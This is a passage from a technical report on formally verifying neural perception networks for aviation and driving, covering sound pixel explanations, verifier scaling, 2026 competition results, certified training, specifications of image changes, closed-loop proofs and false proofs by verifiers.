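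An assessor has to read these counterexamples carefully, because they may also change unknown pixels. Suppose the verifier for the example network uses interval bounds and a search for counterexamples, every input has its full range, and the order is x3, x1, x2. The checks on x3 and then x1 are unknown, so both inputs stay free. With x2 free as well, the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0, 0). FaVeX would mark all three inputs and label x2 as the counterexample input. Yet {x1} alone is a sound explanation, so x2 does not have to stay fixed. The standard procedure with the same verifier returned the smaller set {x2, x3}.

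The algorithm can also violate the paper's own definition, which allows a pixel to be marked only if the verifier could not have freed it together with the invariant ones. In the paper's nine-feature illustration, for example, FaVeX marks the eighth feature even though the standard procedure proves that it can be free. The explanation is still sound, because fixing too many pixels never invalidates the guarantee. An applicant who wanted a tighter result could retest each marked pixel with the unknown pixels fixed.

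Some of the earlier gains disappear on these networks. For MNIST images on CNN-7, with unknown pixels left free, testing pixels in batches took 9,165 seconds per image, while testing them one at a time took 7,980. Reusing the search tree made almost no difference, probably because the search rarely repeats the same divisions in a network with so many units. The narrower counterexample search remained useful on MNIST, where the full FaVeX system took 4,447 seconds and found counterexamples for 207 pixels instead of 142. On CIFAR-10, the full system was only about 5 per cent faster than testing pixels one at a time.

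These figures also depend on the choice of networks and ε. CNN-3 and CNN-7 were trained for certified robustness, at an ε of 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks. De Palma and Urban computed explanations at larger values of ε than those used in training. At the training values, more of the explanations would presumably be empty. At 16/255, the average explanation for CNN-7 fixes 72 per cent of a CIFAR-10 photograph, leaving 28 per cent free to change.

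De Palma and Urban describe networks of this size as small compared with those in many real applications. The images are small too. A 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels to test as a CIFAR-10 image.

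## Verifying perception models of realistic size

A forward-facing camera may deliver frames of 2,073,600 pixels (1920 by 1080). With one verifier query per pixel and one second per query, a sound explanation of a single frame would take 24 days. FaVeX was slower than that, averaging about 6.4 seconds per pixel for CIFAR-10 photographs on CNN-7, and at that rate the frame would take five months. A network that processes whole frames would probably also have more units than CNN-7, which would slow each query further. Extra computers would help only partly, because the deletion algorithm's test of each pixel depends on which pixels are already free.

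### Ways to cut the 24 days

Batches reduce the number of queries when the explanation is small. If every pixel can stay free, the batch method in VeriX+ needs only two queries, one for each half of the frame. Finding a single fixed pixel among two million free ones takes about 21 halvings. If every pixel has to stay fixed, the formula that Wu and colleagues prove gives about 3.1 million queries, or 36 days. Explanations for large networks have not been small so far. Batches also make the early queries harder, since the first one frees a million pixels. If the verifier returns "unknown", the program has to split a batch that might have been safe to free.

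Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels that the program fixes or frees together. Patches of 40 by 40 pixels divide the frame into 1,296 features, which take about 22 minutes to check at one second each. The explanation is still sound but coarser, because one pixel that must stay fixed keeps the other 1,599 in its patch fixed too. In the example network with full-range changes, treating x1 and x2 as one patch gives the explanation {x1, x2}, although {x1} alone is enough.

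Abstraction merges similar units, which makes each query smaller but leaves the number of queries unchanged. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that a counterexample in the smaller network may be a false alarm, in which case the program has to restore some units and try again.

These methods can be combined, but they all assume that the verifier can answer a query about the full network, or a close abstraction of it, in reasonable time.

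### What makes a single query hard

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many of its units are unstable than on its total number of units, which is a poor guide. A unit is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the perturbation set, and only unstable units need case splits. In the example network at (1, 1, 1), no unit is unstable when ε = 0.2. When ε = 0.8, the sum x1 + x2 ranges from 0.4 to 2, so h1 becomes unstable.

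The 2026 verification competition included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and, by a count from its architecture, about 13.6 million ReLU units. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved all 18 robustness queries on it. Some queries varied a single pixel and others the whole image. Proofs at this size are possible only if the bounds leave few units to split, and the number left depends on the size of the changes to the image.

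Another benchmark, Relusplitter, isolates the effect of instability. Its developers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. For example, if x3 lies between 0.8 and 1, the stable unit ReLU(x3) can be replaced by

0.9 + ReLU(x3 − 0.9) − ReLU(0.9 − x3).

The value is always x3, but both new units are unstable. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, settled 52 of 120 queries about original and rewritten networks, while α,β-CROWN settled all 120.

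Input size matters because a unit that combines more pixels has a wider range and is more likely to be unstable. If each input can move by ε, a weighted sum can move by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. One way to avoid this is to describe the image with fewer numbers. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) attaches a mathematical model of the camera image to a landing controller, to verify the controller in terms of the aircraft's state. A competition benchmark for aircraft taxiing similarly puts an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that control the surroundings. Several verifiers settled all 60 queries, but their proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce.

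Loose bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next layer adds and subtracts the results, with all units active. The outputs are 2a and 2b. If a and b lie between −1 and 1, the true range of each output is −2 to 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. Every further pair of such layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the bounds are about a thousand times too wide. Linear bound propagation avoids this error, but it has to approximate each unstable unit, and later layers can magnify the approximation error. Tighter approximations take longer to compute. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks interval bounds as the fastest and loosest method, and α-CROWN, which tunes its linear approximations by gradient descent, as slower but the tightest of the methods that do not split cases.

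### Attention and softmax

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. An attention layer computes a score for each pair of patches by multiplying numbers that both depend on the image. It then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights with the softmax function,

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and uses the weights to average values that also depend on the image.

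Complete verifiers rely on the fact that a ReLU network becomes linear once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. Attention stays nonlinear however many cases the verifier separates. The verifier can still split the ranges of the attention scores into smaller pieces and bound each one, but it has no exact final step to guarantee an answer.

Simple bounds also fail quickly on softmax. If two scores each range from −1 to 1, each weight ranges from about 0.12 to 0.88. When both values to be averaged equal 1, the output is exactly 1 because the weights sum to 1. Interval bounds don't account for that constraint and give a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

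The competition's transformers are therefore tiny. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while the standard ViT-Base model has 12 layers and about 86 million. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the image, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. The two networks correctly classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Even on these networks, with changes of one brightness level and 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 queries. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining queries may not expose an unsound verifier, so ACT's result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

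### Results from the 2026 competition

The competition grew from 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen et al.) to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in 2026 (Ladner et al.). Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT ranked next after α,β-CROWN. All four ran on a cloud machine with one graphics processor.

The table gives the best result on eight of the vision benchmarks, except for the transformers, where it gives α,β-CROWN's result. "Varying inputs" counts colour values, three per pixel, unless the benchmark describes the changes with fewer numbers. Some time limits are averages.

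| Benchmark | Network | Varying inputs | Limit per query | Proved | Counterexample found | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNets, up to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet, 3.6 million parameters | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 200 |
| Vision transformers | up to 76,000 parameters | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| German traffic signs | binarised, up to 1.8 million parameters | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 45 |
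| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small YOLO | YOLOv2 with a reduced backbone | 8,112 | 5 min | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| CCTSDB YOLO | 100,000 parameters | 2 | 6 min | 11 | 28 | 39 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million parameters | 1.2 million | 1 h | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The Collins Aerospace benchmark is the only one with inputs close to the size of a real camera frame. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of its queries. Finding a counterexample only requires running the network on promising images, which is still practical at that size. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about whether a verifier could prove a true property for inputs this large.

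No tool proved a single traffic-sign query either. These networks are binarised, so they round internal values to +1 or −1 to save computation, which makes the output change abruptly. The queries allowed brightness changes of up to 15 levels, and most of the queries were false.

These shares do not estimate how many ordinary images a verifier could handle. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the designers removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already prove, which lowers the shares, but they also chose or modified some networks to make verification feasible, which raises them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these three benchmarks and the small YOLO, so it may have had an advantage on them.

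### Bounding a detector's box

A proof about a detector needs a numerical measure of whether a box is still good enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, define a runway detector as stable at an image if its most confident box has an IoU of at least t with the true box under every allowed change to the image. To verify this, they first use an existing verifier to compute a range for each of the box's four coordinates, then use a second program to find the lowest IoU any box within those ranges can have.

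Suppose the true box runs from 10 to 20 in both directions, and the verifier shows that each edge of the predicted box lies within 1 of the true edge. The simplest way to bound the IoU is to bound each operation separately. The predicted area lies between 64 and 144, and the shared area between 64 and 100. The lower bound on the IoU is therefore

64 / (100 + 144 − 64) ≈ 0.36.

This fails a threshold of 0.5. It is also too pessimistic, because it combines the largest predicted box with the smallest shared area, and no single box has both.

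Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by observing that the IoU falls whenever one edge moves away from its true position, wherever the other edges are. The worst box must therefore have every edge at one end of its range, which leaves 16 boxes to check. Here the worst box is the smallest, which runs from 11 to 19 in both directions. Its IoU is 0.64, so the property holds. Cohen and colleagues prove that no sound method that starts from the same coordinate ranges can give a better bound. This bound can still be pessimistic for the network, because there may be no image that pushes all four edges to their worst positions at once.

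They tested the method on 40 synthetic images from LARD, a dataset of aerial images for runway detection during approach and landing. The images show Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway, and were reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. Based on its architecture, the detector has about 918,000 ReLU units, four times as many as CNN-7. They tested random noise and changes in brightness and contrast, using bounds without case splits. The largest noise level was 0.002, about half a brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

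Distant runways are the hardest cases. The smallest true box in the test covers 70 pixels. If it measures 10 by 7 and each edge of the predicted box lies 1.5 pixels inside it, the IoU is 28/70 = 0.4. The same error would barely lower the IoU for a runway that fills the frame.

The dataset has since grown. *LARD 2.0* (2026) presents enhanced data and benchmarks for landing systems, and its references include YOLO detectors trained on both versions. The network that Cohen and colleagues verified is much simpler than these detectors because it outputs exactly one box and no confidence score.

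### Many boxes and many frames

*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes the steps that such a simple network omits. Most detectors predict many boxes with confidence scores, discard those below a threshold, and then remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression. The common form of this step keeps the most confident box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the rest.

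A tiny change in one box's score can therefore make the detector miss a different object. Suppose box P has a score of 0.90 and box Q has 0.89. Q overlaps both P and a third box R, but P and R do not overlap. The detector keeps P, deletes Q and keeps R. If Q's score rises to 0.91, the detector keeps Q and deletes both P and R, even though R's own score and position did not change.

A verifier would have to consider every order of the scores that the changes allow. The competition's small YOLO predicts 5 boxes in each of 169 grid cells, which makes 845 boxes and 356,590 pairs whose order could matter. The benchmark avoids this by defining its property on the raw boxes, before suppression. Its 66 proofs guarantee that a good box exists at that stage, but not that it survives suppression.

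One second of full-size video at 30 frames per second has about 62 million pixels, so an explanation that makes a one-second query for each pixel would take almost two years. An engineer can verify the frames one by one if the network processes each separately, but if it combines frames, the perturbation set has to cover all of them together. The developers of NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, list video among its supported inputs, but the 2026 competition had no video benchmark.

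Statistical methods avoid most of these obstacles because they need only the detector's final output. Conformal prediction, for example, measures errors on a set of labelled images and enlarges the predicted boxes enough to cover the true ones at a chosen rate. NNV also includes a conformal method for networks and inputs too large for its exact methods, but the conformal method's guarantees are only probabilistic.

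### Training for verifiability

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds on it are tight. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes a basic form of this certified training. For each training image, the program propagates intervals through the network and takes the worst-case scores, with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. It then minimises

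κ · (error on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case scores).

Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to ½. Computing the bounds takes only about two forward passes.

In the example network, the second term could lead training to replace the duplicate units' contribution, 0.8·h2 − 0.7·h3, with 0.1·h2. When x3 varies over [0, 1], this raises the bound on the worst-case margin from −0.2 to 0.5 without changing the function. Accuracy therefore stays the same, but certified training on photographs usually reduces it. This is because keeping the bounds narrow limits how strongly the network can respond to small differences between pixels, some of which help to distinguish the classes.

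Ladner and colleagues give current certified accuracy figures for networks trained with MTL-IBP, a later method of this kind. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
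| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for years. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points at ε = 2/255 and by nearly forty at 8/255.

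Part of the wide network's apparent disadvantage comes from verifier timeouts. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 60.3 per cent, against 66.0 for the standard network. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the true figures would be 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 for the standard one. Nobody can tell which network is more robust until a verifier resolves those cases.

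### Better verifiers or more verifiable networks

Researchers can close the gap between verified networks and the ones in use by improving verifiers until they can handle ordinary networks, or developers can close it by building networks that existing verifiers can handle.

Progress in verification tools supports the first approach. When Katz and colleagues verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, some queries took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries on those networks with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Writing a strong verifier has also become faster. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it settled 3,108 queries in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. However, Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, so it is better evidence of faster engineering than of a breakthrough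 in method. The collision-avoidance networks are also small, with only 300 units and five inputs. Verification still takes exponential time in the worst case, and perception models keep growing.

The competition's own benchmarks favour the second approach. To make verification feasible, the benchmark designers shrank the transformer networks and changed their normalisation, and they replaced most of the YOLO detector and used adversarial training for it. The YOLO benchmark's input is 52 by 52 pixels, while many YOLO detectors in use read 640 by 640, about 150 times as many. No competition result suggests that a verifier could soon prove a useful property of an unmodified detector of that size when every pixel can change.

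But better verifiers are still needed, because α,β-CROWN timed out even on networks trained to be easy to verify. The proposer of the competition's certified-training benchmark argues that progress in such training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation.

For a landing aid that must be certified in the next few years, the second approach is more realistic, because the applicant controls the network's design but not how quickly verifiers improve. The applicant could use a small network on a cropped, low-resolution image and limit the proof to a few well-described changes to that image. As the accuracy figures show, the risk is that a network that is easier to verify may also miss more runways, and a robustness proof does not compensate for that.

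## Which input changes the guarantee covers

A verifier proves the property an engineer gives it, which may not be the property that matters. If the specification lets each pixel change by one brightness level, the proof is correct but does not cover images taken in fog. Faster verifiers do not solve this problem. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presented an efficient complete verifier but left open how to define the changes that keep an image looking the same to a person. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reported that there was still no established way to model the range of real images a system might encounter.

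### Pixel noise and physical changes

Independent changes of up to ε per pixel describe sensor noise fairly well, but most other disturbances change many pixels together or a few pixels by a lot. Suppose a painted line has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt around it 0.3.

| Disturbance | Effect on the image | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Scene 10 per cent darker | every pixel loses a tenth of its brightness | 0.09 |
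| Blur across three pixels | the edges of the line spread | 0.2 |
| Viewpoint shifts the line by one pixel | asphalt replaces paint on one side, paint replaces asphalt on the other | 0.6 |
| Glare on the asphalt | a patch turns white | 0.7 |
| Dirt on the lens over the line | a patch turns black | 0.9 |

A guarantee at ε = 0.05 covers none of these. An unseen airport can't be listed in the table, because there is no original image to measure changes from. Wu and colleagues found larger explanations for unfamiliar images, which might help an engineer notice photographs from a new airport, but these explanations guarantee nothing about the network's output there.

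Raising ε does not help, because the 0.6 needed to cover the one-pixel shift also allows an image in which the whole line has the brightness of asphalt. A verifier would correctly return that image as a counterexample, although no small camera movement produces it. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to using pixel limits for changes of viewpoint.

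Independent changes can also be too severe at a small ε. If a faded line has a brightness of 0.38 on asphalt of 0.30, independent changes of 0.05 can make the line darker than the asphalt. A uniform change in brightness keeps the difference at 0.08, so a network that relies on this contrast could fail a test with independent changes but pass one with uniform changes.

### TaxiNet and the weather

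TaxiNet refers to several networks that guide an aircraft along a taxiway or runway from camera images. The one in Wu's taxiway example uses a wing-mounted camera. Before an image reaches this network, a program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the rest to a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels.

With ε at 5 per cent, the VeriX explanations mark the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. Some also mark the bottom middle of the image, where there is no line. Wu interprets this to mean that the network has to detect the absence of the centreline as well as its presence.

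The six estimates that Wu prints are all within 0.2 metres of the true distance, which is better than typical, since the mean absolute error on the test set is 0.824 metres. The guarantee does not limit this error, because it also covers incorrect estimates.

The proof holds only while the marked pixels keep their exact values. A change in the weather alters those pixels too, so the proof does not support Wu's suggestion that the explanations also apply to modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, and that taxiing "will not be compromised".

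The inference can fail in the example network. At the input (1, 1, 1) with ε = 0.8, {x1} is a sound explanation. Darkening all three inputs by 0.8 gives the earlier counterexample (0.2, 0.2, 0.2). No input changes by more than ε, but the guarantee no longer applies because x1 has changed.

If the verifier finished every query, a non-empty explanation is evidence against robustness, because the verifier found a counterexample for each marked pixel. These counterexamples need not resemble the effects of any weather, so they do not refute Wu's suggestion either. An empty explanation would have proved the suggestion for brightness changes of up to 5 per cent.

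An engineer can test uniform brightness changes much more easily by running the network on every brightened or darkened version of a frame. An ordinary camera records 256 brightness levels, so a change of up to 5 per cent is at most 12 levels in either direction, which gives 25 versions including the original. Real weather is harder to test because it also lowers contrast, makes wet asphalt shine and puts part of the scene in shadow.

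The result also depends on the processing before the network. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a smaller taxiing network that takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. Their program shifts every image so that its average brightness is 0.5, which cancels a uniform change in brightness unless some pixels are already fully black or white. But if a shadow darkens half the image by 0.1, the average falls by 0.05 and the program adds 0.05 everywhere. The shaded half ends up 0.05 darker and the sunlit half 0.05 brighter. A specification for weather should therefore describe the camera frame before this processing.

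### Changes with a few parameters

Engineers can describe many disturbances with a few numbers and let the verifier vary those numbers instead of the pixels. For contrast c and brightness b, the altered image is

x′ᵢ = c·xᵢ + b for every pixel i.

A linear layer in front of the network can compute this, with the original image stored in its weights. The verifier then handles two inputs instead of 1,458, and the pixels change together as they would in a real scene. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) describes twelve similar image transformations, including blurs and geometric changes, and reports that verification time grows only polynomially with image size.

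Rotation is difficult to verify because a pixel's value changes abruptly when an edge passes over it. A common remedy is to split the range of angles and prove each piece separately. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) split rotations of up to 40 degrees either way into 200 pieces for handwritten digits. The verifier proved 82.1 per cent of the pieces but only 15 per cent of the images, because an image is proved only if all its pieces are.

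Durand and colleagues extended this approach to camera movement. For a flat surface such as a sign or a runway, geometry determines which point of the original image each pixel shows after the camera moves. Their program samples the resulting pixel values and fits linear upper and lower bounds to them. It then shifts the bounds, using a limit on how fast the values can change, until they are valid for every movement in the range. A verifier uses these bounds as its perturbation set.

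For a network trained without any robustness objective to detect whether a runway is visible, the verifier certified only 16 per cent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds, so the certified shift is much smaller than the aircraft's movement between two video frames.

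The verifier certified no traffic sign images for rotations of up to 5 degrees or shifts of up to 1 metre. Some of these images may have no genuine failure, because the verifier timed out on 178 queries and the bounds include some images that no camera movement would produce.

The method assumes a flat scene, known lens distortion and an unobstructed view. It also has to fill in whatever enters the frame when the camera turns. The standard experiments filled these areas with black, which can create an artificial border. On small colour photographs with rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, reflecting the image at its edge instead raised the share of images certified from 34 to 42 per cent.

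Sometimes a formula exists but verifiers cannot process it. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study of wildfire detection, has a manufacturer's formula for how the sensor blurs a small fire. The developers trained a network to imitate the formula. Its four inputs are the spot's two offsets, blur width and intensity. A fixed step then inserts the blurred spot into a background image, which goes to the detector. The developers consider the imitation error negligible next to sensor noise, which is plausible, but the proof does not cover that error. They could cover it by proving a limit on the error and letting each pixel of the generated image vary by up to that amount.

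All these proofs also cover only changes in the listed parameters, so a proof for blur and rotation does not cover rain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that a declared operating domain is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute, and no verifier can check whether it does.

### Generative models of the camera

No simple formula describes skid marks or worn paint, but a generative network can learn to imitate such variation from examples. Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 flight simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of a runway. It takes the same kinds of input as the generator in the competition's taxiing benchmark: the aircraft's position, its heading error, and two latent variables meant to capture remaining differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The verifier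 then handles four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

The generator has only four inputs, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible 128-pixel images, and a real frame will almost never exactly match an image that the proof covers. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. For the generator they chose, the worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of an edge line. This shows that the generator imitates its training data well, but those data come from one airport and include no real camera images. They left other weather, other times of day and added pixel noise to future work.

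They also narrowed the specification after seeing early verification results. The generator often produced strange images when a latent variable was near either end of its range, so they cut each range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36 per cent of the latent combinations. By their distance measure, the generator still covered the training images about as well. The change is defensible, but an assessor should know about it, because an applicant could do the same to remove inconvenient counterexamples.

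Another weakness is that a range of ±0.8 for a latent variable corresponds to no clear range of physical conditions. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this with generators in which each latent variable is a physical quantity, such as one that describes the lighting. For taxiing, a generator about as large as that of Katz and colleagues reduced the root-mean-square pixel error on held-out images from 0.0407 to 0.0320. Akinwande and colleagues still trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee relates their generator to the camera it replaces.

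### Proofs about the whole control loop

An error in one frame may not matter if later frames correct it. What an assessor wants to know about a taxiing aircraft is whether it stays on the runway. Katz and colleagues used the steering rule

φ = −0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates of sideways position in metres and heading error in degrees. If p̂ were always 0.8 metres too high and θ̂ were correct, the aircraft would settle 0.8 metres from the centreline, where the rule gives a steering angle of zero. With the runway edges 10 metres from the centre, that is harmless. A limit on the change in one estimate shows neither this nor whether errors in successive frames could add up.

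Katz and colleagues studied the whole loop by dividing the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering angles the combined network can output for any state in the cell and any allowed latent values. The equations of motion then give every cell the aircraft could reach next. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, the aircraft stays on it.

The proof covered aircraft that start anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, but the result was inconclusive for those that start near an edge and point outwards. When the initial heading error was at most 10 degrees, the reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds.

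Treating each step separately overestimates the set of reachable states, because it combines positions and headings that cannot occur together. Interval bounds had the same problem with h2 and h3 in the example network. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) bounds two steps at once. In a taxiing test with coarser cells, this proved safety at 3 seconds, which the one-step version could not do.

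Akinwande and colleagues combined several such techniques to verify a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the car's possible distances from the obstacle and speeds into 10,000 cells. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells unresolved when using a generator of grey images. Their method resolved every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464, and took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. With their own generator of colour images, they had resolved just over 80 per cent of the cells after 550 hours.

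A failure in this analysis can have causes other than perception. Full braking slows the modelled car by 7.93 metres per second each second, so from 20 metres per second it needs about 25 metres to stop. If it starts closer than that, no network can prevent the collision. The specification also lets lighting and weather change independently at every step, 20 times a second. This makes a proof stronger, but a failure might depend on the weather changing unrealistically fast.

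The network that was easier to verify was again less accurate. In ten hours, the method verified 120 cells for a small convolutional perception network and 10 for a larger one with attention, but the larger network's distance estimates had less than half the error.

Another approach replaces the images with error statistics. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses a 24-layer TaxiNet from Boeing. It divides Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and builds a separate probabilistic model of the network's errors for each. The assessor doesn't have to trust a generator, but does have to accept that the dataset's error rates will hold in service. If the model also treats errors in successive frames as independent, it will underestimate the effect of a shadow that causes the same error for several seconds.

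### Objects and conditions as features

A generator with physical inputs also allows more readable explanations, because the features in a sound explanation need not be pixels. They could be the aircraft's position, its heading, the light and the wetness of the surface. An explanation containing only position and heading would prove that no allowed change in light or wetness moves the estimate beyond its tolerance. The deletion algorithm would need four queries, one per feature, instead of 1,458.

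Suppose two conditions determine the example network's inputs, so that x1 = x2 = b, where b is the light on a painted line, and x3 = c, where c is the wetness of the surface. At b = c = 1, with changes allowed over the full range, wetness can vary safely but light cannot, so {b} is the only minimal explanation. For individual pixels, {x1} and {x2} are both minimal explanations. Either could give a false impression of robustness to light, because it holds one pixel bright and lets only the other darken.

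Any weakness in the generator also affects this kind of explanation. Outlining objects in the original photograph avoids that problem, since the program can treat each object as a superpixel. If an outline is wrong, the explanation may mislabel grass as "runway", though the proof about those pixels still holds. But the proof does not cover a runway that moves or changes shape. Durand and colleagues also describe earlier work that adds an encoding network and states the specification in terms of its internal values. They call this efficient but object that it modifies the network.

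### Reading explanations made of pixels

Wu argues that explanations of images are "self-illustrative and thus easier to understand", but reports no user study. The Anchors study described earlier is weak evidence for this claim, because its participants saw short rules rather than hundreds of scattered pixels that must keep their values.

Explanations are most likely to confuse readers when they mark empty regions. Someone who sees marks on blank asphalt in a TaxiNet explanation may conclude that the network has learned something irrelevant. Wu suggests that the network uses those pixels to detect a missing centreline, which is reasonable, but the proof does not establish it. An engineer could test this by drawing a dash there and seeing whether the estimate changes as it would for a real dash. For the "road work" and "no passing" signs, the essential pixels were also in a blank area, the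 white background around the dark symbols.

Wu offers two ways to make explanations easier to read. One colours the marked pixels of a digit by the wrong answer they help rule out, so blank pixels around a "1" might appear as "not 8" or "not 5". The other shows how the explanation changes with ε, so the reader can see which pixels tolerate only small changes. Wu also proposes size as a rough measure of how trustworthy an explanation is, because the smaller explanations looked more sensible. Looking sensible does not show that people understand them, however. To test that directly, researchers could show assessors an explanation and some altered images, and ask them to predict which alterations could change the output.

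## When the verifier itself is wrong

The guarantee behind a sound explanation depends on the program that proved it. The verifier may contain a bug, or it may prove a statement about exact real numbers, although computers round them. The applicant may also convert the network for its final hardware after the proof, in which case the aircraft carries a different network from the one the verifier examined.

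The deletion algorithm may run thousands of queries, but the soundness of its result depends only on the last one answered "proved". Each "proved" answer covers all the pixels freed so far, so the last covers every free pixel in the final explanation. An assessor who doubts the verifier can fix the marked pixels, free the rest and run that query in another tool. The claim that every marked pixel is necessary rests on counterexamples rather than proofs.

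### Programming errors

Developers often test verifiers by comparing their answers. If one tool returns "proved" and another returns a valid counterexample, the first tool is wrong. This comparison misses a false proof when no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou, the verifier that VeriX calls, reported proofs for a whole benchmark of vision transformers, and no competitor could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. ACT's unconfirmed proofs in 2026 are for the same benchmark.

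To test verifiers against known answers, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Any "proved" answer on a query with a planted counterexample is false. They kept only counterexamples that strong searches had failed to find, including a search with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. The table gives the number of false proofs for each network type that had any.

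| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

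PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers. PyRAT also answered fewer queries. On the simplest convolutional networks, it proved 25 per cent of the queries that had no planted counterexample, while α,β-CROWN proved 45 per cent. No tool gave a false proof on the 16 ordinary ReLU networks, which most resemble the networks in the published work on sound explanations.

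The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window over the image and averages the values inside it, and the library assumed that the window moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. An assessor who used one of these tools to confirm the other could have received the same false proof twice. The library's developers have since fixed the error, and both verifiers have adopted the fix. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial solver.

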